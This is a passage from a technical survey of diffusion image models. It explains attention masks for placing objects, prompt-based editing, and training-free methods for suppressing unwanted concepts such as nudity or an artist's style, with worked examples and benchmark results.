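The prompt's words may still receive little attention. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports that in FLUX.2, 22% of the attention from image locations went to the 33 tokens of a fixed template around the prompt, and only 1.6% went to the prompt's own words, of which there were about eight. Doubling the weight of every prompt word would raise their share to only about 3%. The template tokens may also carry some of the prompt's meaning, as padding tokens do in Stable Diffusion.

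The text tokens also change during generation. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) examined them in models that take a reference image as well as a prompt. The text tokens picked up properties of the reference that words can express and passed them to the new image, while pixel-exact details went directly from the reference to the new image. So even if a mask stopped the new image from attending to the reference, the properties that words can express could still reach it through the text tokens.

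*DifFRACT* (2026) found that most text features at a late layer no longer responded to the content of particular words. Many responded instead to control tokens, such as the end-of-prompt marker. This may be because earlier layers have already passed the words' content to the image tokens. If so, editing a word's vector in the last layers would have little effect.

### Stitch: separate sketches, then one picture

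Many transformer methods control these routes with an attention mask $M$, which adds 0 to the scores of allowed connections and $-\infty$ to forbidden ones:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} + M\right)$$

Suppose a location inside a box has attention scores of 2 for "dog", 1 for a neighbour inside the box and 1 for a location outside it. Without a mask, the weights are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Masking the outside location changes them to 0.731, 0.269 and 0. Unlike a bias or a loss, the mask reduces the blocked weight to exactly zero in that layer.

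Bader, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *STITCH*, use such masks to place objects without training or changing the latent by gradient descent. Given a prompt such as "a dog left of a bus", Stitch works as follows:

1. GPT-5 divides the prompt into one short prompt per object and proposes a box for each. GPT-4 supplies a one-word background prompt.
2. The image model starts a separate sketch for each object and for the background. In an object's sketch, locations inside the box can't read from image locations outside it. Outside locations can't read the object's words, and those words can't read from outside locations.
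3. After 10 of 50 steps (6 for Qwen-Image), one attention head shows which locations inside the box belong to the object.
4. Stitch cuts out these parts of the latent and puts them on the background sketch.
5. The model finishes the combined latent with the full prompt and no masks.

A cross-attention mask in a U-Net could also stop locations outside the box from attending to the object's words. The other two rules are needed because the object could otherwise take in content from its surroundings, directly or through its words. Locations outside the box can still attend to those inside it, but Stitch discards the outside locations when it cuts out the object.

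To choose the head for step 3, Bader and colleagues generated 80 pictures of single objects. They compared each head's mask partway through the run with the outline that SAM, a segmentation model, drew on the finished picture. The best head in FLUX had an IoU of 0.62 and covered 92% of the object on average. This IoU is close to the 0.65 that DAAM reached with maps from a complete run, although pictures of single objects are an easier test.

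### What Stitch gains

Bader and colleagues tested Stitch on PosEval, a benchmark with six tasks of 100 prompts each and four pictures per prompt. Three tasks specify the positions of two, three or four objects. "Negative" prompts use phrases such as "not left of", and "relative" prompts place one object on the same side as another or on the opposite side. The last task adds attributes such as colours. A detector finds the objects, and a program checks their relations. These automatic checks matched human judgments 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the task, while people agreed with each other 91% of the time.

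| Share of correct pictures, without → with Stitch | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.34 → 0.53 | 0.22 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| Three objects | 0.06 → 0.22 | 0.06 → 0.44 | 0.40 → 0.67 |
| Four objects | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.61 |
| Negative | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.49 → 0.93 |
| Relative | 0.06 → 0.27 | 0.03 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.43 |
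| Positions and attributes | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.15 → 0.44 | 0.61 → 0.77 |
| Average | 0.21 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.71 |

Stitch improved every model on every task, but even with Qwen-Image, 39% of the four-object pictures were wrong. LMD, an older training-free method that also uses boxes from a language model, averaged 0.46, higher than Stitch with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some of Stitch's gain comes from GPT-5, which interprets phrases such as "not left of" before the image model starts. That interpretation probably explains much of Qwen-Image's improvement on the negative prompts. PosEval, like VISOR, checks relations between objects but not how closely each object fits its box.

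The masks improve placement but can make the result look like a collage. With the masks alone, FLUX placed two objects correctly in 81% of pictures, but human raters found only 68% visually coherent. Cutting the objects out tightly raised coherence to 99% but lowered correct placement to 51%. The final version keeps a wider margin around each object, which gives 70% correct placement and 95% coherence. Leaving the masks on for more steps also improved placement but reduced coherence, which fell steeply between 10 and 20 steps.

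The separate sketches also add computation. If each needs its own pass through the model, a picture with four objects and a background takes 5 × 10 + 40 = 90 passes instead of 50.

### Editing an existing picture with a new prompt

Prompt-to-Prompt copies attention maps word by word, which is harder in newer transformers because of how their text encoders split words. The T5 encoder used in FLUX.1 splits "panda" into "pan", "d" and "a" but keeps "dragon" whole, so replacing one with the other shifts every later token. Copying the full joint attention matrix would then apply old weights to the wrong words. Shin and colleagues therefore copy only the queries and keys of the image tokens and leave those of the text tokens unchanged. This works even when the two prompts have little in common, and it gives nearly the same results as copying the image-to-image block of the matrix. It is also faster,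 because computing the full attention matrix explicitly can take up to three times as long as the optimised routines models normally use.

They copy during the first 20% of the steps, a share similar to that of the masked phase in Stitch. They tested 60 pairs of original and edited prompts. The table shows the results for FLUX.1, where LPIPS measures how much the picture changed.

| Method | LPIPS | CLIP score for the new prompt |
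|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same seed | 0.579 | 0.359 |
| Switching prompts after 20% of the steps | 0.251 | 0.311 |
| Copying image queries and keys | 0.369 | 0.339 |

Copying falls between the two simpler methods on both measures. It keeps more of the original than starting again with the same seed, and follows the new prompt better than a late switch.

To confine an edit to one object, Shin and colleagues make a mask from the image-to-text block. They tested models from 2 billion to 12 billion parameters, and the maps marked the right places in all of them but were noisier in larger models. Using 100 prompts, they compared the map from each layer with outlines from a segmentation model. The middle layers usually gave the cleanest maps, while very early and late layers were noisy in every model. They keep the best five layers for each model and blur the maps slightly. Blurring did not change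 which layers were best in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but in FLUX.1, three layers dropped out of the top five and the other two changed rank. A layer that looks too noisy to use may therefore still contain a good map.

The amount of copying is harder to adjust in models that need only a few steps. In a four-step version of FLUX.1, copying in every layer for a single step could make the edited picture almost identical to the source. Shin and colleagues therefore copy in only the first 38 of its 57 layers.

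Newer models don't necessarily preserve photographs better. On PIE-Bench, Shin and colleagues' method had a structure distance of 0.025 with FLUX.1, while Prompt-to-Prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a distance of 0.011 (lower is better) with Ju and colleagues' corrected inversion. Shin and colleagues attribute their weaker result to the inversion method they used and to the benchmark's small, simple pictures.

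Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit with *FreeCus*, which transfers a subject's appearance from a reference picture, as MasaCtrl does in U-Nets. FreeCus adds keys and values from the picture to FLUX.1's joint attention. Doing so in every layer made the model largely copy the picture and neglect the prompt, so the method uses only ten layers.

### Adjusting the strength of an edit

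Users often want something between no edit and a complete one. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing*, offer a continuous control, based on the observation that the keys within a layer cluster around a common vector. They take the average key $k_{bias}$ of a group of tokens, such as those of the source image, and treat each key as this average plus a deviation. Two factors then rescale the parts:

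$$\hat k_i = \lambda\, k_{bias} + \delta\,(k_i - k_{bias})$$

Suppose a query's score with the average key is 3, and the deviations of two source locations add 1 and −1. Their scores are then 4 and 2, so the first location gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the second. Raising $\delta$ to 1.1 changes the scores to 4.1 and 1.9, which increases the ratio to about 9.0. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.1 instead adds 0.3 to both scores, so both locations gain weight relative to the instruction while the ratio between them stays the same. Either change takes about four lines of code and works with fast attention routines.

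On Qwen-Edit, a version of Qwen-Image for editing, raising $\delta$ from 0.95 to 1.15 gradually increased consistency with the source from 8.3 to 9.2 on a learned quality scale. Prompt following fell from 8.4 to 6.9, mostly after $\delta$ passed 1.05, so the useful range is narrow. Changing $\lambda$ alone had no steady effect, although the arithmetic suggests it should. A rival method that blocks attention below a threshold had the highest overall score in the comparison, 7.40, compared with 7.32 for the best setting of $\lambda$ and $\delta$. Zhang, Niu and colleagues report, however, that the rival's effect changed abruptly and that it tended to distort pictures. Their own method was less reliable on editors built from ordinary text-to-image models, and in one of three cases it lowered the overall score.

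### Competition between the prompt, the layout and the image

Adding layout tokens to joint attention doesn't ensure that the image tokens use them. *Laytrol* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition among image tokens, the global prompt and the layout tokens. The base model was trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, so its image tokens rely mostly on the global prompt and give the layout little attention. A box for the dog can therefore have little influence on the picture even though it is in the input.

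Laytrol adds trained copies of FLUX.1's layers, which process the layout and add their output to the main network's. During training, it blanks the global prompt half the time so the model has to use the layout. In a shorter training run on COCO, this step alone raised the mean IoU from 64.9% to 71.3%. Starting the new layers from copied parameters instead of random ones had a larger effect, raising it to 75.7%, and the full design reached 76.8%. With full training, Laytrol reached 80.1%, only slightly more than the 79.7% of GLIGEN, an older U-Net method, but its images had a better FID.

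*Layer-wise Instance Binding for Regional and Occlusion Control in Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the competition without training. Its method, LayerBind, develops each object in a separate branch for the first 20% of the steps. Each branch normally reads from its own prompt and the surrounding background, but the background can overwhelm a small object. LayerBind cuts the link to the background in the layers where text has the strongest influence, while the background still reads from the object and adapts to it. It then merges the branches from back to front, so the user can decide which object covers which. Cutting the link to the background raised the score for correct overlaps from 38.4 to 51.0 out of 100.

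Complete isolation can make an object look out of place, so other methods relax the masks. *DCText* (2025), which draws text in images, uses one mask that isolates each region and another that lets regions read from the background for smoother transitions. *Shifting the Breaking Point of Flow Matching for Multi-Instance Editing* (2026) also combines a strict mask with a relaxed one that lets all the edited objects read from one another and from the source image. *Editing Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) keeps the instructions for different objects strictly separate but uses soft-edged biases between each instruction and the image.

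*PromptPack* (Zalewski, Munir and colleagues, 2026) puts short regional prompts into unused padding positions of the text input and uses masks to bind each prompt to its region. The user also marks which pixels must change, which may change and which must stay. After decoding, PromptPack copies the original pixels back into the protected area, which reduces the error there to nearly zero. This protects the rest of the image much more directly than attention can, but it doesn't ensure that the requested object appears, and stronger restrictions can prevent it from forming. In a user study, people preferred PromptPack 87% of the time over the FLUX editor it builds on.

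### Masks or trained modules

Chen, Bai and colleagues compared LayerBind with several other methods on FLUX.1, using BindBench, their own test with three to five overlapping objects. Like LayerBind, RAGD needs no training, while the other three competing methods in the table add trained layout components.

| Method | Training | Layout accuracy | Correct overlaps | Image quality | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
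| FLUX.1 without boxes | none | not tested | 18.9 | 31.0 | none |
| RAGD | none | 36.6 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 168% |
| LayerBind | none | 92.2 | 52.6 | 29.7 | 30% |
| CreatiLayout | yes | 85.2 | 43.6 | 28.7 | 148% |
| InstanceAssemble | yes | 67.2 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 7% |
| CreatiDesign | yes | 61.1 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 224% |

The two training-free methods are at opposite ends of the table, so being training-free doesn't determine a method's accuracy, speed or image quality. All the methods reduced image quality compared with plain FLUX.1. LayerBind sometimes produced objects that were incomplete or looked detached from the background, and it followed implausible layouts poorly.

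Papers report different scores for the same models on the spatial part of T2I-CompBench. Chen, Bai and colleagues report 39.1 for plain FLUX.1 and 60.3 for CreatiLayout, while Huang and colleagues report 28.6 and 35.8. Laytrol's 47.4 and LayerBind's 70.6 on this test therefore don't show which method is better.

Training takes a lot of computation up front, and some trained modules also slow generation and use more memory. Laytrol took 500,000 training iterations on eight H100 processors. It raises the time per picture from 2.9 to 6.4 seconds and memory use from 32 to 56 gigabytes. A version with a sixth as many added layers takes 4.3 seconds but places objects less accurately. Training can also pull the pictures towards the style of the training set. Huang and colleagues try to avoid this by training on pictures that FLUX itself generated.

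A trained module can be much smaller. In *Appearance Pointers*, Sajnani, Gryaditskaya and colleagues (2026) add about 400 million parameters, 3.3% of the base model, and train for three days on eight A100 processors. The module runs once per picture instead of at every step. As with Laytrol, the global prompt leaves out the objects half the time during training. For regions described in text, the module reached a mean IoU of 40.4%, compared with 33.8% for DreamRenderer, a training-free method, and 41.0% for InstanceDiffusion, an older trained one. The test data came from the same synthetic collection as the training data, which probably favours the new module. The module followed the regions less well when there were ten or more.

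For occasional use on an open model, masks cost less than training a small module, and LayerBind's results suggest that they can be just as accurate. A service that generates millions of similar layouts could recover the training cost. Neither approach is reliable enough to use without checking the finished picture.

### Closed models

Only the developers of a closed model can access its attention layers, so users can change only the inputs the provider accepts, such as the prompt or a reference image. If the provider applied a mask internally, users could not confirm that it was active or that it covered the right region.

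Some parts of these methods work outside the image model, so they can be used with closed models. A language model can plan a layout, as in Stitch, and describe it in the prompt, though the image model may not follow the description. A user can generate a draft with an open model and submit it to the closed model as a reference picture. After an edit, the user can paste the original pixels back around the changed area, as PromptPack does, if the closed model has kept the picture aligned with the original.

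## Keeping a named concept out of the picture

A service that promises "no nudity" has to keep nudity out of every picture, including those whose prompts never mention it. It could block finished pictures that break the rule, but then the user gets nothing, even if only a small part of the picture contains nudity. Suppression methods instead change the sampling so that the model produces a permitted picture. Their designers must choose how to detect the concept during sampling, how strongly to correct each step, and where in the image to apply the correction. The simplest method detects nothing and applies the same correction everywhere.

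### Subtracting with a fixed weight

Negative guidance needs three noise predictions at each step: $\epsilon_c$ with the user's prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_n$ with the unwanted concept as the prompt. The difference between the last two gives the direction $d$ that leads toward the concept, and the sampler subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_c - \lambda\, d, \qquad d = \epsilon_n - \epsilon_\varnothing$$

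A fixed weight $\lambda$ shifts the prediction even when the picture has nothing to do with the concept, because $d$ doesn't vanish in that case. Suppose a prompt for a nude pushes the prediction three units along $d$, and a prompt for a bowl of fruit doesn't push it along $d$ at all. With $\lambda = 1$, two units of nudity remain in the first picture, while the fruit moves one unit away from nudity, which can needlessly alter its colours or composition. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 removes the nudity but moves the fruit three units.

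Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, measured this side effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 1,000 benign COCO captions as prompts. Fixed negative guidance against nudity lowered the CLIP score (multiplied by 100), which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 31.10 to 30.49. The guidance added no time, presumably because the software replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the unwanted concept and so needs no third prediction.

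### Early ways to vary the correction

Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion in 2023. It compares the prompted prediction with the concept's prediction for each number in the latent. According to *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it corrects only the numbers where the prompted prediction exceeds the concept's by less than a set margin. The correction begins after a warm-up of 7 steps in the strong version, 10 in the medium and 15 in the weak. Waiting protects the composition but also gives the unwanted concept time to form.

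Users of Safe Latent Diffusion still set its strength largely by choosing a version in advance. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested four versions on COCO captions in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The CLIP score was 26.8 without protection, 26.4 with the weakest version and 24.4 with the strongest.

Dynamic Negative Guidance, which Koulischer and colleagues proposed in 2025, adjusts the weight at every step. It estimates the probability $p$ that the unwanted concept is present and multiplies the correction by the odds, $p/(1-p)$. The odds are 1 at a probability of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a small error in a high estimate changes the correction a lot.

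The method suits models that draw one of a fixed list of classes. With free text, "not nudity" isn't a single alternative to which a model can assign a probability. When Choi and colleagues re-implemented the method for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimates rarely came close to 1 and the correction stayed negligible unless they raised a temperature setting. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced the CLIP score on benign prompts from 31.27 to 30.53. At high temperatures, some benign pictures came out saturated or blurred. Capping the weight reduced this damage but generally let more nudity through. Choi and colleagues have a rival method, and they changed one of the original approximations because it had worked poorly in their tests.

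### The smallest change that reaches a threshold

Choi and colleagues' own method, Concept Removal Guidance, replaces the probability with a score for how strongly the concept is present. The score estimates how much more likely the emerging picture is under the unwanted concept than under an empty prompt, on a logarithmic scale. A diffusion model can't compute these likelihoods directly, but distances between its noise predictions can stand in for them:

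$$P_t = \frac{k}{2}\Big(\lVert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n\rVert^2\Big) + H_t$$

The first distance measures how far the user's prompt moves the prediction from an unprompted one. The second measures how far the prediction still is from the unwanted concept. The presence $P_t$ is therefore high when the prompt has a strong effect and that effect resembles the concept. $H_t$ adds up similar comparisons from earlier steps, using the predictions the sampler applied. The constant $k$ weights the current step, whose clean estimate predicts the finished picture.

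To derive this formula, Choi and colleagues assume that the model is perfectly trained and that the pictures that could still emerge from a noisy latent follow a Gaussian centered on the clean estimate, with a width that doesn't depend on the prompt. The resulting score is convenient, but its convenience doesn't settle whether it can be wrong.

Multiplying out the squares shows how to lower the score:

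$$\lVert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n\rVert^2 = 2\,\epsilon_c\cdot d + \lVert\epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon_n\rVert^2$$

The square of $\epsilon_c$ cancels, so the presence depends on $\epsilon_c$ only through its dot product with $d$. Moving the prediction at right angles to $d$ has no effect on the score. The shortest route to a lower score is straight along $-d$, and subtracting $\omega d$ lowers the presence by $\omega k \lVert d\rVert^2$. To bring the presence down to a threshold $\tau$, the weight must be

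$$\omega = \frac{P_t - \tau}{k\,\lVert d\rVert^2} \quad \text{if } P_t > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

As an example, suppose the sampler is at its first step, where $H_t$ is zero, and $k = 2$. The squared distance from the prompted prediction is 0.7 to the unprompted prediction and 0.2 to the one for the unwanted concept, so the presence is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the squared length of $d$ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.1, the weight is (0.5 − 0.1) / (2 × 0.4) = 0.5. The correction changes the two squared distances to 0.35 and 0.25, which lowers the presence to the threshold of 0.1. If the presence had been 0.08 before the correction, it would already have been below the threshold, and the sampler would not have changed the prediction.

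In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the weight by 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of making the smallest change, because this removes the concept more reliably. In the example, the weight would become 0.9 and the presence would fall to −0.22, well past the threshold. Their actual settings for that model are $k = 16$ and $\tau = 30$.

### What the threshold saves

The following results are for nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same 1,000 benign prompts. The FID here compares pictures generated with and without the protection, so it measures how much the method changed them.

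| Method | CLIP score | FID against unprotected pictures | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31.10 | none | 3.20 |
| Fixed negative guidance | 30.49 | 51.7 | 3.20 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 30.79 | 56.0 | 4.82 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 30.85 | 36.1 | 4.80 |

Concept Removal Guidance changed benign pictures the least, and Choi and colleagues also report that attacks succeed much less often against it than against fixed negative guidance. It takes 50% longer than unprotected sampling because each step needs an extra noise prediction. A high FID doesn't necessarily mean worse pictures, because two different sets of 1,000 equally good pictures also differ in their statistics.

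The threshold accounts for much of the benefit. Lowering it from 30 to 0 raised the FID to 52.1, about the same as fixed guidance. Raising it to 45 reduced the FID to 31.2 but let more nudity through on two of three sets of adversarial prompts. The wording of the concept also affects the FID. Choi and colleagues describe nudity with seven terms, which they chose by measuring how strongly candidate terms registered in unsafe pictures. Using eight terms from a language model instead raised the FID from 36.1 to 40.2.

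On newer models, Concept Removal Guidance loses almost all of its FID advantage over fixed guidance. Both methods scored 44.8 on SDXL, and on Stable Diffusion 3 they scored 35.5 and 35.8. For Stable Diffusion 3, one reason may be that Choi and colleagues set the threshold to 0, which lets the correction act on many more pictures. Concept Removal Guidance still had the higher CLIP score on SDXL, at 32.07 against 31.71. Removing two concepts at once, nudity and violence, raised the FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 43.2 and the time per picture to 6.42 seconds.

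### Classifiers and learned schedules

A separate model can also detect the concept. Safe Text embedding Guidance, from Na and colleagues (2025), runs a trained classifier on the clean estimate during sampling and uses the result to adjust the prompt's embedding, leaving the formula for combining noise predictions unchanged. The detector doesn't depend on the diffusion model's own predictions, but the method requires extra computation and a suitable classifier for each concept. In Choi and colleagues' test, it also substantially degraded results on benign prompts, with a CLIP score of 29.53 and an FID of 65.4.

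*SafeGuide* focuses on the timing of the correction, which rises and falls over the sampling run in a bell-shaped curve. A small policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets when the curve peaks and how strong it is, based on the meaning of the prompt and the stage of sampling. This replaces hand-picked warm-up periods and weights with learned ones, but requires a training phase.

### Finding the concept in attention maps

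All the global methods correct the whole noise prediction, so if one person in a crowded street scene is nude, the correction can also alter the buildings and the other people. Li and colleagues therefore use cross-attention maps to locate the concept and correct only that region.

An ordinary map for "nude person" isn't accurate enough for this. In one example from Li and colleagues, it spread into the background and highlighted a cat, perhaps because cats are also unclothed. They improve the map by adjusting the vectors of the words, without changing the model's weights. To do this, they generate five unsafe and three safe pictures in various styles, some including dogs and cats, and use a segmentation model to outline the nude areas. They then optimise the word vectors until their maps match the outlines, which are blank for the safe pictures. During later generations, the method compares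 the optimised vectors with the image queries at each step. It doesn't add them to the prompt, so locating the concept doesn't affect the picture.

The strength of the correction at location $u$ depends on the size of the detected region and on the map's value $A_u$ there:

$$S_u = 5 \cdot \frac{\text{area where } A \ge 0.5}{\text{area of the picture}} \cdot T(A_u)$$

$T$ rescales the map values to run from 1 for the faintest detection to 5 for the most confident. If a nude figure fills 20% of the picture, the first part of the formula, the area term, is 1, and the strength ranges from 1 to 5. If the figure fills 2%, the strength ranges only from 0.1 to 0.5. Li and colleagues introduced the area term after finding that three marble statues of different sizes needed different strengths.

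On 1,000 COCO captions, the protection didn't reduce agreement with the prompt. The protected pictures averaged 0.72 on a vision-language model's score for how well they matched, compared with 0.70 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. The protection also changed the pictures less than the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion did, with an FID against the unprotected pictures of 23.7 rather than 41.1. Safe Latent Diffusion's weak version changed them about as little, with an FID of 23.3, but removed far less nudity.

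Even so, a method that acted only on nudity should hardly change pictures of kitchens and buses. The low cutoff may explain the changes. The method corrects every location with a map value of at least 0.01, so it may weakly correct much of an ordinary picture.

The method starts correcting after five steps. This is too late for some prompts that trigger a memorised unsafe picture, because the composition can settle within those steps.

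### Steering vectors in cross-attention

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) corrects what cross-attention passes to the image, using a steering vector prepared in advance for each concept. The researchers generate pictures from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". In each cross-attention layer, they average the outputs over all image locations and pairs, then subtract the average without the concept from the average with it. The steering vector $s$ is this difference scaled to length 1. They use 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.

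During generation, the dot product of $s$ with a location's cross-attention output $o_u$ measures how much of the concept is present there. The method subtracts a multiple of that amount:

$$o_u \leftarrow o_u - \beta\,\max(s\cdot o_u,\,0)\,s$$

Detection, strength and location thus all come from one calculation. The dot products were high where Snoopy appeared in a picture, but low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. Because the method uses the layer's output instead of the prompt's wording, it could also remove Mickey Mouse from a picture requested as "a mouse from Disneyland".

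Suppose $s = (1, 0)$ and a location has the output (3, 4), so the dot product is 3. With $\beta = 1$, the result is (0, 4), which removes the concept but also shortens the vector from 5 to 4. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta = 2$, which gives (−3, 4). This vector points away from the concept and keeps the original length of 5.

The maximum in the formula, called clipping, matters for benign content. A location with the output (−3, 4) already points away from the concept, and the formula leaves it unchanged. Without the maximum, $\beta = 2$ would turn it into (3, 4), pushing the location toward the concept. Clipping helped on 30,000 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the CLIP score was 31.34 without protection, 31.09 with protection and clipping, and 30.69 with protection but no clipping.

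Without the clipping, the rule becomes a fixed matrix multiplication, which developers can build into the model's weights in advance so that protection adds no time per picture. Gaintseva and colleagues describe this for SDXL and SANA, a transformer that still has separate cross-attention. They take the vectors from faster, one-step versions of these models and use the same vector at every step of the full model.

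CASteer's pictures had a slightly better FID than the unprotected model's, 13.0 against 14.0. Because the unprotected model has its own score, FID here can't have been measured against that model's pictures, so a good score doesn't show that benign pictures stayed the same. In the 2026 conference version, Gaintseva and colleagues also use steering vectors to add a concept or replace one object with another.

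### Replacing the concept region by region

Pushing a picture away from nudity doesn't determine what should appear instead, so Kil and colleagues' method supplies an alternative. A user first divides a broad concept into families, such as naked bodies and suggestive poses for sexual content. Each family has a list of unwanted phrases, a list of safe counterparts such as "clothed body", and optionally some example pictures.

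The method times its correction by comparing the direction in which the user's prompt moves the noise prediction with the direction in which the broad concept moves it. Correction starts when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 for nudity in most tests, and continues until the end of the run. At that threshold, the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) would trigger correction because their cosine is 0.71, while (1, 2) and (1, 0) would not because theirs is 0.45. Unlike the presence score in Concept Removal Guidance, the cosine doesn't depend on how strong the prompt's effect is.

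To decide *where* to act, the method computes attention maps for each family, one from the phrases and one from the example pictures, and assigns each location to the family with the highest value. In each family's region, it then replaces the unwanted content with the safe counterpart:

$$\epsilon^* = \hat\epsilon_c + g \sum_f M_f\,\big(\epsilon_f^{\text{safe}} - \epsilon_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

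Here $\hat\epsilon_c$ is the prediction after classifier-free guidance, $g$ is the strength, and $M_f$ is the mask of family $f$. For a naked body, the bracketed term is the difference between the predictions for "clothed body" and "naked body".

The masks alone don't indicate whether the concept is present, because each map is normally rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and so, like a DAAM mask, is never empty. The method uses the cosine for that. The masks are also soft. With the published settings for nudity, a location that receives no attention still gets at least 27% of the full correction, so the background isn't fully protected once the method has started.

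The CLIP score on COCO captions nevertheless fell only moderately, from 26.8 for the unprotected model to 26.3 with protection. In a separate test with settings for seven kinds of harmful content, the average score was 25.5. It dropped to 24.0 when Kil and colleagues removed the cosine test and corrected every step.

The main drawback is that the method is slow. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it runs the network about 11 times per step instead of twice, and a picture takes 14.0 seconds instead of 2.6. Cutting the run from 50 steps to 10 brings the time down to 2.8 seconds, but the method then removes less of the harmful content. Someone also has to write the lists and tune the settings. The best strength ranged from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment.

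SafeCtrl, another region-based method, trains a small add-on module to find and weaken unsafe content. It lets the model generate what appears there rather than prescribing a replacement.

### Restricting information flows in transformers

In a transformer with joint attention, an unwanted concept can reach the picture from the prompt, from a reference picture, or from other parts of the image. Yang and colleagues, who traced these routes in FLUX.1, look for the concept where it arrives, so they don't need to know its source. Their method works as follows:

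1. In advance, generate two unsafe pictures, outline the unsafe areas with a segmentation model, and store the attention outputs at those locations as anchors.
2. During sampling, compare the attention output at each image location with the anchors, and mark the locations where the average similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Discard isolated marks, keep the larger connected areas, and widen them slightly.
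4. At the marked locations, weaken attention to the prompt and the reference picture, and strengthen attention to unmarked parts of the image.
5. In the first few steps, also mix random noise into the outputs of the core area, to remove what the concept has already contributed.

For a marked location $i$, with attention scores $a_{ij}$ and values $v_j$, the new output is

$$o_i = (1-\alpha)\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(\lambda_{ij}\,a_{ij})\,v_j + \alpha\,\epsilon$$

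The factor $\lambda_{ij}$ is below 1 for sources to weaken and above 1 for sources to strengthen, and $\alpha$ sets the share of noise. If a marked location has a score of 2 for "nude" and 1 for an unmarked neighbour, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 change the scores to 1 and 1.5, which lowers the weight of "nude" to 0.38. The rule works as intended only when scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by 0.5 raises it.

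Targeting nudity did little harm to benign images. On 1,000 COCO captions, the CLIP score was 31.32, compared with 31.31 without protection. But five rival methods scored between 31.09 and 31.32 on the same captions, so this test doesn't distinguish the methods well. When the target was weapons, the score fell to 30.92, and applying the noise at every step lowered it further, to 30.02.

Generating a safe picture takes 21 seconds, compared with 19 for unprotected sampling, and a picture that needs correcting takes 25. Safe Latent Diffusion took 31 seconds on the same model, about 1.6 times the unprotected time, but Kil and colleagues measured a factor of about 3.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These ratios depend heavily on the base model and the implementation.

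### Unwanted changes to permitted content

COCO captions mostly describe everyday scenes that have little in common with nudity or violence, so they are an easy test of side effects. Removing one artist's style while keeping others is harder, because the styles to keep resemble the one to remove. Choi and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked GPT-4o and 30 people to identify the artist in pictures meant to imitate Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio or Rembrandt.

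| Method | Other artists recognised by GPT-4o | Other artists recognised by people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90% | 80% |
| Fixed negative guidance | 74% | 82% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 70% | 72% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 78% | 82% |

The measured side effects depend a good deal on who or what checks the pictures. GPT-4o recognised the permitted styles less often after every method, while people noticed a loss only with Dynamic Negative Guidance. When Choi and colleagues removed the actor Brad Pitt from SDXL, the share of protected pictures in which GPT-4o-mini recognised other actors fell from 93% to 76%. For Qwen3-VL, another vision-language model, it fell only from 100% to 96%.

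CASteer had a similar effect on styles. After it removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised other artists' styles 86% of the time, down from 95%. Images in those other styles also changed by 0.30 on the LPIPS measure, compared with 0.05 for UCE, a method that edits the model's weights. But UCE left Van Gogh's style as recognisable as before, so its lower score doesn't show that it can remove one style without affecting others.

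Removing one character can also weaken related ones. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy, two methods that retrain the model, ESD and Receler, weakened Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. A third, SPM, preserved those characters but removed less of Snoopy. CASteer fell between these extremes.

For nudity, the closest permitted content would include medical illustrations and classical paintings. A method that suppresses the visual concept cannot tell these from pornography, because the difference often lies in the picture's purpose. Yang and colleagues recommend using their method for content that is unacceptable in any context, and adding context-aware moderation or human review for medical, educational, artistic and journalistic pictures.

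## How suppression holds up against adversarial prompts

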